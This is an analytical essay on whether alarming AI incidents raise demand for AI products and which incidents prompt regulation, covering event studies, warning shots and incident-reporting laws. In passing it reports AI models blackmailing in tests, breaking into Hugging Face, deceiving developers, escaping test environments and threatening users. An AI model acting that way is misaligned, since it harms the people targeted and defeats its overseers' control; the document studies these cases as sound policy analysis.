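These cases are an imperfect contrast with the alarms over powerful models, because the remedies disrupted AI companies much less. A company can filter requests for nude pictures and remind teenagers to take a break without delaying its next model. The European regulation specifies that the ban should not stop companies from developing the technical ability to generate such images. By contrast, Kevin Hassett's idea of proving each frontier model safe before release would have affected every developer's main product.

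Protecting children also appeals to politicians who agree on little else. A conservative who dislikes regulation and a Green who distrusts technology companies can both vote against fake nudes of schoolgirls, and neither has to explain how the vote affects competition with China. The successful proposals combined identifiable victims with modest demands, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

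The European ban passed in a law that otherwise mostly eased the burden on industry. The law postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and policing, by up to 16 months. Parliament gave the package final approval by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. "We are pressing the pause button on the AI Act," said Arba Kokalari, one of the two members who led work on the law, in the European Parliament's *AI Act*. The Greens/EFA group, which claimed credit for the amendment banning nudification, called the wider package deregulation.

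## Why evidence of danger can raise demand

Grok probably gained users because people learned what it would let them do. Frightening news about a frontier model could raise demand in other ways. Observers may infer that a dangerous system is capable, buyers may want protection, and companies and governments may fear that a rival will get the technology first. People may also trust a company more when it admits something that seems to hurt it. Even a very harmful incident can leave a developer better off if other people bear most of the harm.

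### How a frightening feat can make a company more valuable

An invented example shows how the inference from danger to capability works. Suppose investors think there is a 30% chance that a company's new system is highly capable, and that otherwise it is weak. A capable system is worth 100 to them and a weak one 20, so they value the system at 44 (0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 20). Then it does something alarming, such as breaking into another company's network. A capable system had a 40% chance of doing this and a weak one only 5%. Bayes' rule gives the new probability that the system is capable:

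(0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 0.12 / 0.155 ≈ 0.77

The expected value rises to about 82, a gain of 38. If the incident also raises the expected harm to society by 100, the company still gains unless it has to bear more than about 38% of that harm.

But if a weak system was just as likely to cause the incident, perhaps because somebody left a customer database open, investors learn nothing about capability. The company bears its share of the harm with no offsetting gain.

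| Invented example | Feat that usually needs a capable system | Incident equally likely with a weak system |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the system is capable, afterwards | 77% | 30% |
| Expected value to investors, afterwards | 82 | 44 |
| Company's gain if it bears none of the harm | 38 | 0 |
| Company's gain if it bears a quarter | 13 | −25 |
| Company's gain if it bears half | −12 | −50 |

Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, imagines Ford publishing a slick paper to warn that its F-150 pickup trucks might burst into flames. He calls the AI industry's version of this "doom trolling" and gives as an example a June 2026 Anthropic report about AI that improves itself beyond human control. Unlike a warning about truck fires, this kind of warning can make the product look more capable, because only an extremely capable AI system could improve itself beyond human control.

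The gain also depends on what investors believed beforehand. If they had already been 95% sure the system was capable, the same feat would have raised its value only from 96 to about 99.5. So an obscure laboratory, as OpenAI was in 2019, has much more to gain from an alarm than a company investors already consider a leader.

A prediction of danger is weaker evidence of capability than a feat performed by a model. *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026) summarises the economist Michael Spence's 1973 model of signalling, in which cost makes a signal credible. If strong and weak firms can send a signal equally easily, it doesn't help anyone tell them apart. Any laboratory can warn about extinction, but few could have built a model that broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic's blackmail test was also a poor way to tell developers apart, because several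 companies' models failed it.

The State of AI's *AI Companies Spent Three Years Selling Fear* (2026), an opinion piece on a marketing site, argues that extinction warnings served as product demonstrations and earned AI companies an "apocalypse premium" in their valuations, but it does not measure this premium. If Spence is right, investors should pay very little extra for warnings alone.

Even a real feat may give a developer little advantage if its competitors can match it. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) examines how share prices moved after the release of two strong Chinese models, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3. The laboratories with the largest losses competed directly with the new models and lacked equally strong assets elsewhere. Investors seem to have reacted to the number of credible suppliers at a given price. By the same reasoning, a test showing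 that every leading model can do something frightening might make the whole industry look stronger without giving any one company an edge.

### Buying protection and fearing a rival

The best evidence that alarm can create demand for protection is that gun sales rose after some mass shootings and that security executives credited Mythos with bringing them customers. But the money does not necessarily go to the company that raised the alarm, and CRN reported that security companies' shares at first fell after Mythos.

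Protective demand also requires something to buy. A security chief worried about hackers can pay for software that finds flaws, but nobody sells a product that protects a customer from human extinction. The closest equivalent is funding a careful developer. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) describes Dario Amodei's case for building the most powerful AI, with strong guardrails, before less careful competitors do. It also reports that Anthropic raised $30 billion in February at a $380 billion valuation. Amodei's argument may have persuaded some investors, but many would presumably have invested anyway because they expected Anthropic to grow.

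Governments are a clearer case, because a dangerous ability may be what they want. A model that can break into networks is useful to an intelligence agency, which helps explain why officials rushed to get Mythos. Axios also cites Alex Karp, whose company Palantir sells software to the military. He argued on CNBC that without military support for AI, it would be very hard to explain to Americans why they should accept the disruption. A frightening technology is easier to justify if an enemy might otherwise get it first.

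Fear of a rival also weakens the case for caution. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research survey chaired by Yoshua Bengio, notes that a company that delays a model for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious competitor. Countries may face a similar trade-off if they think others are not taking precautions. President Trump gave this kind of reason for postponing his executive order.

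But a company can fear a rival's useful, safe AI just as much. Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026) sums up the laboratories' message as "Get on the AI train or get left behind", which works without mentioning danger. Competition is therefore a good explanation for why alarms so rarely slow the industry down, but a poorer one for why they would increase sales.

### Experiments on warnings and willingness to buy

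People tend to believe a statement that seems to damage the person making it. A company that warns about its own product may therefore sound more honest, including when it describes what the product can do.

The most relevant experiments are about cigarettes and medicines. In *Warnings of Adverse Side Effects Can Backfire Over Time*, Steinhart, Carmon and Trope (2013) showed 71 smokers an advertisement for a new cigarette brand and let them order packs at $2 each. Half saw a version with a health warning. The warning reduced the average order from 3 packs to 0.75 among smokers who expected delivery within a day, but increased it from 0.87 packs to 5.16 among those who expected to wait three months.

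In a second experiment, the delay came between the advertisement and the offer. Women who could buy an artificial sweetener straight after seeing the advertisement ordered far less of it if they had seen a warning. Women who got the offer two weeks later ordered an average of 2.92 packages if they had seen the warning and 0.80 if they had not. Steinhart and colleagues propose that people thinking about something distant pay less attention to particular side effects and more to whether the message seemed trustworthy. In their experiment with a hair-loss drug, the warning made the advertisement seem more trustworthy after two weeks but not immediately.

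INSEAD Knowledge, a magazine from Carmon's business school, points out that regulators can miss this effect because they usually test a warning right after people see it. If the effect is real, it could matter for AI, since a large company may take months to choose a supplier.

These results are tentative because each group had fewer than 20 people on average, and orders varied so much that one or two heavy smokers could have produced a large part of the difference. The experiments also did not test how people respond when a company volunteers a warning against its own interest. In pilot studies, most participants refused to believe that a company had included the warning voluntarily, so any trust it earned came from hearing both sides. An AI company's voluntary warning might earn more trust, or it might arouse suspicion.

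Other experiments with warnings have had mixed results. In *Pilot randomized controlled trial testing the influence of front-of-pack sugar warning labels*, conducted in Singapore, one of two labels significantly reduced purchases of sugary products. *Evaluating source credibility effects in health labelling using vending machines* found that a health label from a highly credible source increased sales in a British hospital, but only at the machine in the emergency department and only for card payments. This may be because people waiting there resented the advice.

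*Safety Nudges* (2026) studied AI more directly, giving 45 people a tool that displayed warnings while they used a chatbot, for instance when an answer might be overconfident or made up. Afterwards, 38 of them said they had become more cautious but still found AI useful, and their overall trust did not change measurably. So a warning doesn't necessarily drive away existing users. But none of these experiments offered people an AI subscription or shares in an AI company, and a label about a doubtful answer is much milder than a warning that the product might attack somebody.

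### How much of the harm companies bear

In the invented example, the company gained overall unless it bore more than 38% of the harm. Real developers probably bear less than that for many harms, though nobody has calculated the share. The *International AI Safety Report* calls this a market failure because many potential harms fall on people who neither make nor buy the product. It gives the example of fake intimate images, where the price of the software does not reflect the harm to victims.

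*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) gives some indirect evidence by comparing 1,901 AI incidents with the securities filings of the companies involved. The filings covered half of the incidents the study could match, and system failures far more often than harms to society. The results suggest that disclosure catches up only where someone can hold companies to account. The study did not connect the incidents to lawsuits, fines or share prices, so an undisclosed incident may have cost the company nothing, or the company may have kept a real financial risk from its shareholders.

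Ordinary hacking shows a similar pattern. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, by Marechal, Celeny and colleagues, covers incidents from 2012 to 2022 and finds no statistically significant effect on share prices overall, although data breaches lowered them by about 1.3%. The companies studied were mostly victims of the hacking. A developer whose product does the hacking is further removed from the damage, unless a court orders it to pay damages.

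A company also cannot lose more than it is worth, so the share of the harm it can pay for shrinks as the harm grows, and would be tiny in a catastrophe.

### How an event study would test the claim

Share prices offer a way to check whether investors reward danger. An event study, like the one of gun makers' shares, first estimates how a share normally moves with the market, then calculates:

abnormal return = actual return − return predicted from the market

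Suppose a share normally rises by 1.5% on a day when the market rises by 1%. If the market rises by 1% on the day of an incident and the share rises by 4%, its abnormal return is 2.5 percentage points. Researchers usually add up the abnormal returns over several days and average them across many events.

A good way to test whether investors infer capability from danger would be to collect unexpected AI incidents, sort them by how much ability they required, and compare the developers' abnormal returns. If investors do make this inference, a developer's shares should do better after an impressive break-in than after a careless data leak. A rise in the share price alone would be weak evidence, because companies often announce an alarming finding together with a new model and its test scores.

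For years this test was nearly impossible to run on the most important companies. OpenAI and Anthropic were valued only at funding rounds, which were months apart, and much else happened in between. Google was listed, but its share price mostly reflected its other businesses. Anthropic has had a market price since its November listing, but two weeks of trading is too little to estimate how its shares normally move. Its joint statement with OpenAI about cryptography came out on a Saturday, when the stock exchange was closed.

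Some problems would remain even with more data. The textbook chapter *Event Studies* warns that an abnormal return describes what happened to a price, which is not necessarily the effect of the event. The market used as a benchmark may also react to the news. *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026), from the economics consultancy Brattle, gives the example of bad news about the chipmaker Intel that raises the shares of its competitor AMD. An industry index containing AMD would then rise, making Intel's loss look larger than it was. This is a serious difficulty for studies of AI news, which can move a large part of the stock market at once. An alarm that lifted every AI company's shares would also lift the benchmark, so a study could miss much of the effect.

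### What happened to share prices after AI incidents

Studies of listed companies have mostly found that AI failures cost shareholders money. In *Are companies better off with AI?*, Song, Deng and Wang (2024) examined 120 failures of AI services and found that they reduced the companies' value. Small firms lost more than large ones, and recent failures did more damage than older ones. Failures of accuracy hurt share prices most, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness.

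*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) reports an average abnormal loss of 21% across five firms. With so few firms, one very bad case could account for much of that average. The financial industry as a whole lost 0.13% over three days.

These results fit the second column of the invented example. When a company's AI service gives wrong answers, investors have no reason to think better of the company's technology. Most of these businesses presumably used AI rather than building frontier models. The results therefore do not rule out a gain for a developer whose model does something frightening and difficult.

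In *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, Ceccarelli and Wang (2026) studied stock returns after the release of ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. They left out technology firms and sorted the rest by ESG score, a rating of how well a company manages environmental, social and governance risks. Over the next two weeks, the lowest-rated fifth of companies had abnormal returns of −2.9%, compared with about +1% for the highest-rated fifth. The gap was wider among companies more exposed to AI, and ratings for data privacy and security mattered most. The same pattern appeared after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, an event that raised doubts about safety without revealing a better product.

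So investors seem to treat AI as a source of danger as well as profit, at least for companies that use it carelessly. But from January 2023 to December 2024, a portfolio that bought the low-rated, AI-exposed companies and bet against the high-rated ones gained about 55%. Ceccarelli and Wang interpret this as compensation for bearing the risk of a rare disaster. Investors may instead have overreacted to ChatGPT and later corrected themselves.

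Good news about capability can lift AI-related shares relative to others without any alarm about danger. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) covers 29 releases by leading developers, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, and finds that shares with high exposure to AI outperformed those with low exposure around the release dates. To show that danger adds to this effect, researchers would have to find a larger rise than an ordinary release of equal ability would have produced.

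Attention is a poor substitute for that evidence. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) studied 31 companies around several pieces of AI news early in 2026. Around one of them, in February, trading roughly doubled in the shares of both older service firms that AI agents might replace and the software and infrastructure firms used for comparison. Only some of this attention led to sharp price falls. A warning can likewise get a lot of publicity without changing what anyone will pay.

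### Why airlines avoid the subject

Danger presumably does not reliably increase sales, since airlines keep it out of their advertisements. Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, draws on research by the historian Richard Popp, who found that by the 1930s American airlines had unwritten rules against advertisements showing mountains, night flying, large bodies of water or maintenance work. Any of these might make a reader think of a crash.

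Pan Am broke the taboo in the 1980s by advertising its security during a wave of hijacking and bomb threats. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. According to the aviation-security expert Glen Winn, the bombing finally convinced the industry to stop using the word "safe".

Gioino thinks Anthropic is making the same mistake. Its television advertisement "There's hope in hard questions" showed a burning house, a crowd being scanned by facial recognition and rows of tombstones, while a voice asked whether people can trust AI. Altman wrote that he had thought it was satire. Gioino accepts that Anthropic's warnings appeal to engineers, corporate buyers and investors, who see them as diligence, but argues that the general public learns to associate AI with danger.

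The comparison with passengers fits some customers better than others. Passengers gain nothing from the danger of a crash, and a parent choosing a chatbot for a child is in a similar position. But a company buying a tool to find flaws in its own software needs the very ability that makes the tool frightening. The State of AI suggests another division, between early enthusiasts who find danger exciting and corporate purchasing officers who fear choosing a reckless supplier. This seems right, though The State of AI doesn't cite any purchasing officers to support it.

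Ordinary AI advertising is much more like airline advertising. In *Unveiling Hype Patterns in AI Advertising*, Zhu, Yao and Lupetti (2026) analysed 53 promotional videos for generative AI tools aimed at designers and other creative workers. The videos often presented the technology as magic, using names such as "magic media" and "magic design". Zhu and colleagues argue that this language hides problems such as copyright infringement and lost jobs.

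Fear can also turn voters against the industry. Only 26% of American voters viewed AI positively in an NBC News poll that Axios cited in March 2026. Several AI chief executives privately told Axios they were nervous about a movement to ban AI by the 2028 election. The State of AI cites a Quinnipiac poll in which the share of Americans expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55% in a year. Neither poll shows how much of this hostility came from the companies' own warnings.

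### Executives soften their warnings about jobs

By the middle of 2026, several executives sounded more optimistic about AI's effect on jobs. Altman had told *The Atlantic* in 2023 that "Jobs are definitely going to go away, full stop", according to Gizmodo (2026). Three years later he said he was "delighted" to have been wrong about how quickly entry-level office jobs would disappear. Amodei warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level jobs, but a year later he emphasised that companies could use it to do more with the same resources. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, complained to Fortune (2026) about predictions of "extreme things" that had not come true.

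Axios' *AI evangelists chill out on worker-bloodbath rhetoric* (2026) notes that this change in rhetoric came just before the expected stock-market listings of OpenAI and Anthropic, and amid growing consumer hostility. The State of AI repeats a claim by Newport that some investors had privately asked founders to stop frightening customers. If so, these investors thought fear was bad for sales.

The executives may also have changed their minds because of the evidence. 凤凰网's *美国科技巨头态度突变* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Wall Street Journal* article, cites the economist David Autor, who suggested that executives had noticed the labour market was not collapsing and had also realised it was bad business to say their product would destroy the economy. It also cites a survey by the consultancy EY-Parthenon in which the share of chief executives expecting AI investment to cause large job cuts fell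 from about 46% in January 2025 to 20% in May 2026. Most of those executives presumably had no AI to sell. Amodei wrote in June that lasting job losses remained possible and that he had wanted to give policymakers and businesses a better chance to adapt.

The softening did not extend to every danger. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) reports that within two weeks in June, both companies published papers calling for a global slowdown in frontier AI, released new flagship models and filed for stock-market listings. The warnings about catastrophe became much louder in September.

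One reason may be that talk of extinction harms the industry less than talk of unemployment. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Extinction was the weakest theme in every demographic group. A company that wanted to sound powerful without provoking much opposition would therefore do better to warn about extinction than about layoffs. But an executive who sincerely feared extinction and had changed his mind about jobs would talk the same way.

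## Which features of an incident move regulators

Public hostility matters to AI companies mainly if officials act on it, and officials have acted much more firmly on some incidents than on others. The table compares nine AI cases by features that might explain the difference. It leaves out the cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026, which are too recent to have a settled outcome, so they can serve as a test.

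| Case | Identifiable victims | Realised harm | Clear cause | Who disclosed it | Independent confirmation | Capability signal | Ready remedy | Authority able to act | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | No | No | No event | Developer | Partial | Moderate | No | No | Voluntary norm |
| Extinction warnings, 2023 | No | No | No event | Executives and researchers | Impossible | Weak | Partly | President, for reporting only | Voluntary promises, then a binding reporting rule, since revoked |
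| Blackmail tests, 2025 | No | No | Disputed | Developer | Partial | Weak | No | No | None traced |
| Espionage report, 2025 | Unnamed | Yes | Yes | Developer | No | Moderate | No | No | None traced |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | No | No | No event | Developer, after a leak | Yes | Strong | Partly | Only through export controls | Voluntary order |
| Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 | One company | Yes | Yes | Victim, then developer | Yes | Strong | No | Partly | Voluntary promise |
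| Extinction warnings, September 2026 | No | No | No event | Employee, then executives | Impossible | Weak | No | Only Congress | Voluntary accord |
| Grok's sexualised images, 2025–26 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Public from the start | Yes | Weak | Yes | Yes | Binding EU ban |
| Teenage suicides, 2024–25 | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Families | Partial | Weak | Yes | Yes | Binding state laws |

The Hugging Face break-in is the most useful comparison with the two cases at the bottom. It had a victim, real damage, a known cause and outside confirmation. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that this and other breaches had led some technology and government leaders to renew calls for curbs on AI. But the break-in had produced no binding rule by early October. No bill on testing unreleased models was close to passing, and the state attorneys general who wanted to act had to rely on consumer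 law. The victim was also forgiving, whereas the parents of the dead teenagers campaigned for new laws.

It may be too early to judge. California's companion-chatbot law came a year after the first family sued, and Congress took 17 months to respond to the *Exxon Valdez* spill.

Both incidents with a strong capability signal led to voluntary measures, while the two clearest binding results followed incidents that revealed little about what AI can do, possibly because officials want access to a powerful model and worry about losing it to a rival country. But the binding rules also cost the industry much less than a limit on frontier models would have, and the table is not enough to separate these explanations.

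### What nine cases can and cannot show

These nine cases are famous, unlike most incidents. The AI Incident Database, a public collection based mainly on news reports, held 1,200 incidents in October 2025, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Many of those presumably had identifiable victims and led to no new law. A comparison that leaves them out cannot show how often an incident with victims leads a regulator to act.

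Nine cases are also too few to show which of the eight features matter. Even if each feature were a simple yes or no, the eight could combine in 256 ways. Four of the nine cases involved realised harm, and those four include the two with the clearest binding results. If the binding results had fallen on two of the nine cases at random, both would have been among those four one time in six, which is too often to rule out luck.

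The entries are also judgements made after the outcome was known. The European ban on nudification apps looks like a "ready remedy" partly because it passed, but the legislators leading work on the bill left it out of their first draft. The study of state gun laws after mass shootings avoided this problem by hiring readers who did not know its purpose.

A small set of cases is better for disproving simple rules than proving them. The espionage report described realised harm but did not produce binding regulation within a few months, so realised harm is not enough to do that. A clear cause is not necessary either, since California passed its chatbot law even though the companies disputed what had caused the deaths.

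### The ozone hole and the five conditions for a treaty

International agreements are harder to reach than national laws because no government can outvote the others. A comparison of past warning shots, from Three Mile Island to COVID-19, found that they were more likely to lead to agreements when five conditions already held:

- An established body had the expertise and standing to convene governments and draft a treaty.
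- The evidence of what had caused the harm was clear.
- The harm crossed borders.
- The main governments had compatible political incentives.
- Somebody had a workable solution.

The hole in the ozone layer had all five features. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light. The chemical industry lobbied successfully against regulation for about ten years. In 1985 scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica.

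By that time the UN Environment Programme had set up a framework for negotiations, and its director, Mostafa Tolba, was skilled at brokering compromises. DuPont, a leading producer of CFCs, came to support regulation because it had substitutes it expected to sell at a profit. The Reagan administration disliked regulation in general but backed a strong treaty, partly because the evidence had convinced Secretary of State George Shultz. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. The treaty began with limited cuts that governments could tighten later, and it penalised trade with countries that stayed out. Every country eventually ratified it, and the world has phased out 98% of the ozone-depleting substances it used in 1990.

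A binding agreement does not require identifiable victims. Countries adopted the Montreal Protocol although nobody could name anyone the ozone hole had injured. It probably helped a great deal that the largest opponent could make money from the remedy. AI has no obvious equivalent, because a developer told to stop building more capable models has no substitute product to sell.

COVID-19 disrupted people's lives far more but changed international law less. Although the World Health Organization already existed and the harm reached every country, governments disagreed about where the virus came from and competed for vaccines. Their pandemic agreement took more than three years to negotiate, gave nobody direct power to enforce it and did not include the United States.

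The five conditions are a rough guide, since they come from a few well-known cases and overlap. Governments can also act without a warning shot. They negotiated the Antarctic Treaty and the Outer Space Treaty before any major disaster in either place.

### Seventeen events in the history of self-driving cars

Self-driving cars provide more events to count, and Abraham and colleagues examined 17: three fatal crashes, eight regulatory actions, three company decisions and three deployment milestones. They compared the level of incidents in the AI Incident Database in the six months before and after each event. The study therefore measures the level of incidents journalists reported, not whether regulators responded.

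None of the differences was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests. Incidents also changed in the opposite direction from what the researchers expected after eight of the 17 events. They fell after four of the nine events expected to be followed by more incidents, and rose after four of the eight expected to reduce them.

Abraham and colleagues attribute this partly to how quickly companies react. Uber suspended its tests within nine days of a fatal crash in Arizona in March 2018, so the six months after the crash include both the shock and Uber's response. The explanation is plausible, but the lack of significant results does little to support it. The database contained only 75 relevant incidents over 128 months, with none in more than half of those months, so the analysis could easily have missed an important effect.

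Their comparison of the database with California's collision reports is more informative. The state requires companies that test self-driving cars to report every collision within ten days. The monthly number of these reports had almost no correlation with the number of incidents in the database (0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match). After the robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations in October 2023, news coverage increased the number of incidents in the database, while the company's reported collisions fell nearly to zero. A regulator relying on the news would have concluded that the danger was growing.

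The study also contrasts self-driving cars with deepfakes. The few companies that run the cars need government permits, and "when a regulator called, someone answered," as the researchers put it. Deepfake software had no such owner, because anonymous users had copied it thousands of times. This fits what happened after the Grok scandal. Officials could put pressure on X, but most of the popular nudification websites stayed online after the European ban took effect. An identifiable company may matter to regulators as much as an identifiable victim does.

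### Is it wise to wait for a warning shot?

Many people who worry about AI hope that a small disaster will persuade governments to act before a large one. Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, considers this hope callous and doubts that a small disaster would have that effect. Elmore imagines an AI system that runs intensive-care equipment and kills several thousand patients. One hospital blames a power cut and another blames a faulty software update, while lawyers look for explanations that protect their clients. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has lost interest.

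Elmore argues that an event works as a warning only if people already know what it would mean, recognise it quickly and can see what to do next. Most of the work therefore has to happen before the event, through public education and campaigning.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern argues, more sceptically, in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By definition nothing terrible happens, so the same incident can look like a narrow escape or like proof that the danger was exaggerated. Gwern's example is Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot persona that threatened its users. People found the threats funny because Sydney could not carry them out, and Microsoft treated them as bugs to patch. Someone who promises to take a risk seriously after a warning shot may therefore only be promising to do so once an incident convinces them.

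Gwern also describes how people get used to near misses. Each one passes without consequence, so people take slightly larger risks until several faults coincide. OpenAI's decision to let its tests continue after the June alert is a good example.

The ozone hole was a warning shot that governments acted on, so Gwern's conclusion that there will be no warning shots is too strong. Governments could interpret the hole because Molina and Rowland had published an explanation eleven years earlier. This supports Elmore's emphasis on preparation and suggests that preparation can reduce the ambiguity Gwern describes.

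Others argue that AI regulation does not require a disaster. In the past, politicians could usually wait for an accident because it was unlikely to kill them, but an extreme AI failure could kill everyone. If they understood this, they would treat AI like a military threat. Governments grasped the importance of nuclear weapons before anyone had detonated one, and after the Second World War both superpowers at least professed to want disarmament.

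The nuclear comparison also supports the opposite conclusion. Governments hurried to build nuclear weapons after grasping how destructive they would be, and the superpowers never agreed on how to disarm. An official who learns that AI could be extremely dangerous might likewise decide to get it first. The warnings of September 2026 got politicians' attention without a disaster, but led only to a voluntary accord.

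The most practical proposals are for campaigners to prepare for the next incident by writing legislation, recruiting supporters, and deciding who will explain the event to the public and who will brief officials. They expect the first 72 hours to matter most, because people decide early whether one company made a mistake or the whole industry has a problem. Some also want government institutes to combine worrying test results into a prominent report every six months, since the public may get used to frequent small alarms.

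Preparing a proposal before a disaster follows Kingdon's advice to have a solution waiting, and little is lost if no disaster comes. It does not guarantee a stricter law, though, because companies can prepare just as well and usually have more staff. Developers also hold much of the best evidence about near misses and may lose business or freedom by revealing it. Preparation therefore works much better if the law requires developers to report near misses.

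### What the law counts as an incident

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions that decide when developers must report an incident. In the European Union's AI Act, a "serious incident" covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. These are all harms that have already happened, so a near miss does not count.

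California's SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" in four ways, three of which require harm. The theft of a frontier model's weights, for instance, triggers a report under the clause on stolen weights only if it results in death or injury. The fourth definition covers models that deceive their developers and raise catastrophic risk, and it applies even if nobody is hurt.

The final version of New York's RAISE Act adopts California's definition of an incident. An earlier version tied incidents to much larger harms, such as death or serious injury to at least 100 people or $1 billion in damage. Like California, New York now covers one kind of near miss but not most others.

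| Event | California and New York | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| A model escapes its developer's control and injures someone | Covered | Covered if the injury is serious |
| A model deceives its developer in ordinary use and raises catastrophic risk, but harms nobody | Covered | Not covered |
| A model breaks out of a test environment, without deception or harm | Not covered | Not covered |
| A system breaches laws protecting fundamental rights, without physical harm | Not covered | Covered |

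(Each law applies only to certain developers and systems, and the table compares the definitions alone.)

Under a narrow definition, the developer decides whether and when to disclose a near miss. This affects several features compared across the AI cases, including who discloses an incident and whether outsiders can confirm it. Sidhu and colleagues note that other high-risk industries systematically collect reports of near misses and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

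One reason to define incidents narrowly is that officials cannot read everything. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and a duty to report every broken rule would have produced more reports than the agency receiving them could handle. In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes a way to limit what gets reported. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write an argument that the model does not threaten national security. Any event that weakened a claim in that argument would be an incident, even if it harmed nobody, and the developer would have to notify the government within 24 hours. Officials could then investigate and require relevant developers to improve their security.

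Ortega modelled this proposal on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. It would catch many near misses that current laws don't cover. But it applies to models that the public can already use, so it would have missed the unreleased prototype that led the attack on Hugging Face. Ortega suggests that developers could write similar arguments for models they use internally, which now looks more urgent than covering public models.

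A reporting duty can reveal only incidents that someone notices. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38% of the incidents.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on December 5 had caused no known harm. None of the three definitions would clearly have required a report, but the government knew long before the public. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had been privately telling officials since the summer about surprisingly fast progress in mathematics relevant to encryption. The companies had not cracked encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

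This gave officials months to prepare, which is what advocates of early reporting want. It also let officials and companies agree on a message before anyone else could question it. The message was still confusing. On November 30, Anthropic published a separate, theoretical attack on the newer standards meant to replace today's encryption, and independent cryptographers considered the attack impractical. Two days later, the NSA warned about encryption already in use but didn't explain whether its warning was connected to that attack.

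Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, cleared up part of the confusion by telling journalists that the NSA's warning concerned a discovery separate from Anthropic's research. He said "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). His confirmation gives the warning stronger support than Anthropic had for its espionage report, but it is not fully independent because Britain learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels. Whitehouse also did not identify the affected algorithms. Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. That is sensible if publication would help attackers, but it prevents outside cryptographers from judging how serious the weaknesses are.

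Even a confirmed danger with an agreed solution, the post-quantum standards, did not immediately produce a stricter deadline. Caputo and colleagues report that eight large technology companies, including Google, Apple and Microsoft, publicly backed the NSA's call to adopt the standards faster. Britain's NCSC also advised urgent action, but its target for finishing the most important work stayed at the start of 2031, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC Post-Quantum Cryptography Advice*. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, plan to finish their own migration in the first half of 2027.

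Officials had less power over the research itself. *The New York Times* reported on December 3 that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause work on cryptography and to confine any further research to a small team that coordinated with the agency. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), neither the NSA nor the companies had confirmed or denied this. VandeHei also reports a request to pause and says it is unclear whether every company complied.

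The joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI mentions restricted access and stronger safeguards but no pause. It cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. That argument is reasonable, and it also favours companies that want to continue.

VandeHei compares the NSA's role to a secret regulatory regime. The comparison partly fits because a request from an intelligence agency is hard to refuse, particularly after the government forced Anthropic's best models offline in June. But a regulator normally has published rules, and a court can review its decisions. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, instead used a voluntary promise from September as the standard for the companies' conduct in December, reminding them to act responsibly "as they committed in the historic White House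 Accord".

The warning also had commercial effects. Cybersecurity shares soared and bitcoin plunged during the week, according to Caputo and colleagues. Investors apparently expected demand for protection and, as with Mythos, expected much of it to benefit companies other than those that had found the danger.

If the earlier cases are a guide, the first binding rules, such as deadlines for government networks and perhaps for contractors and banks, will come where officials already have authority. Other organisations will mostly get advice. Limits on what AI companies may research are likely to remain informal and partly secret, because no victim is campaigning for a law and the agencies that fear this ability may also want to use it. An attack that exploited the weaknesses and emptied people's bank accounts would change several of those features at once, and therefore the forecast. If Congress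 restricts this kind of research by the end of 2027 without such an attack, the features compared here will have been a poor guide.
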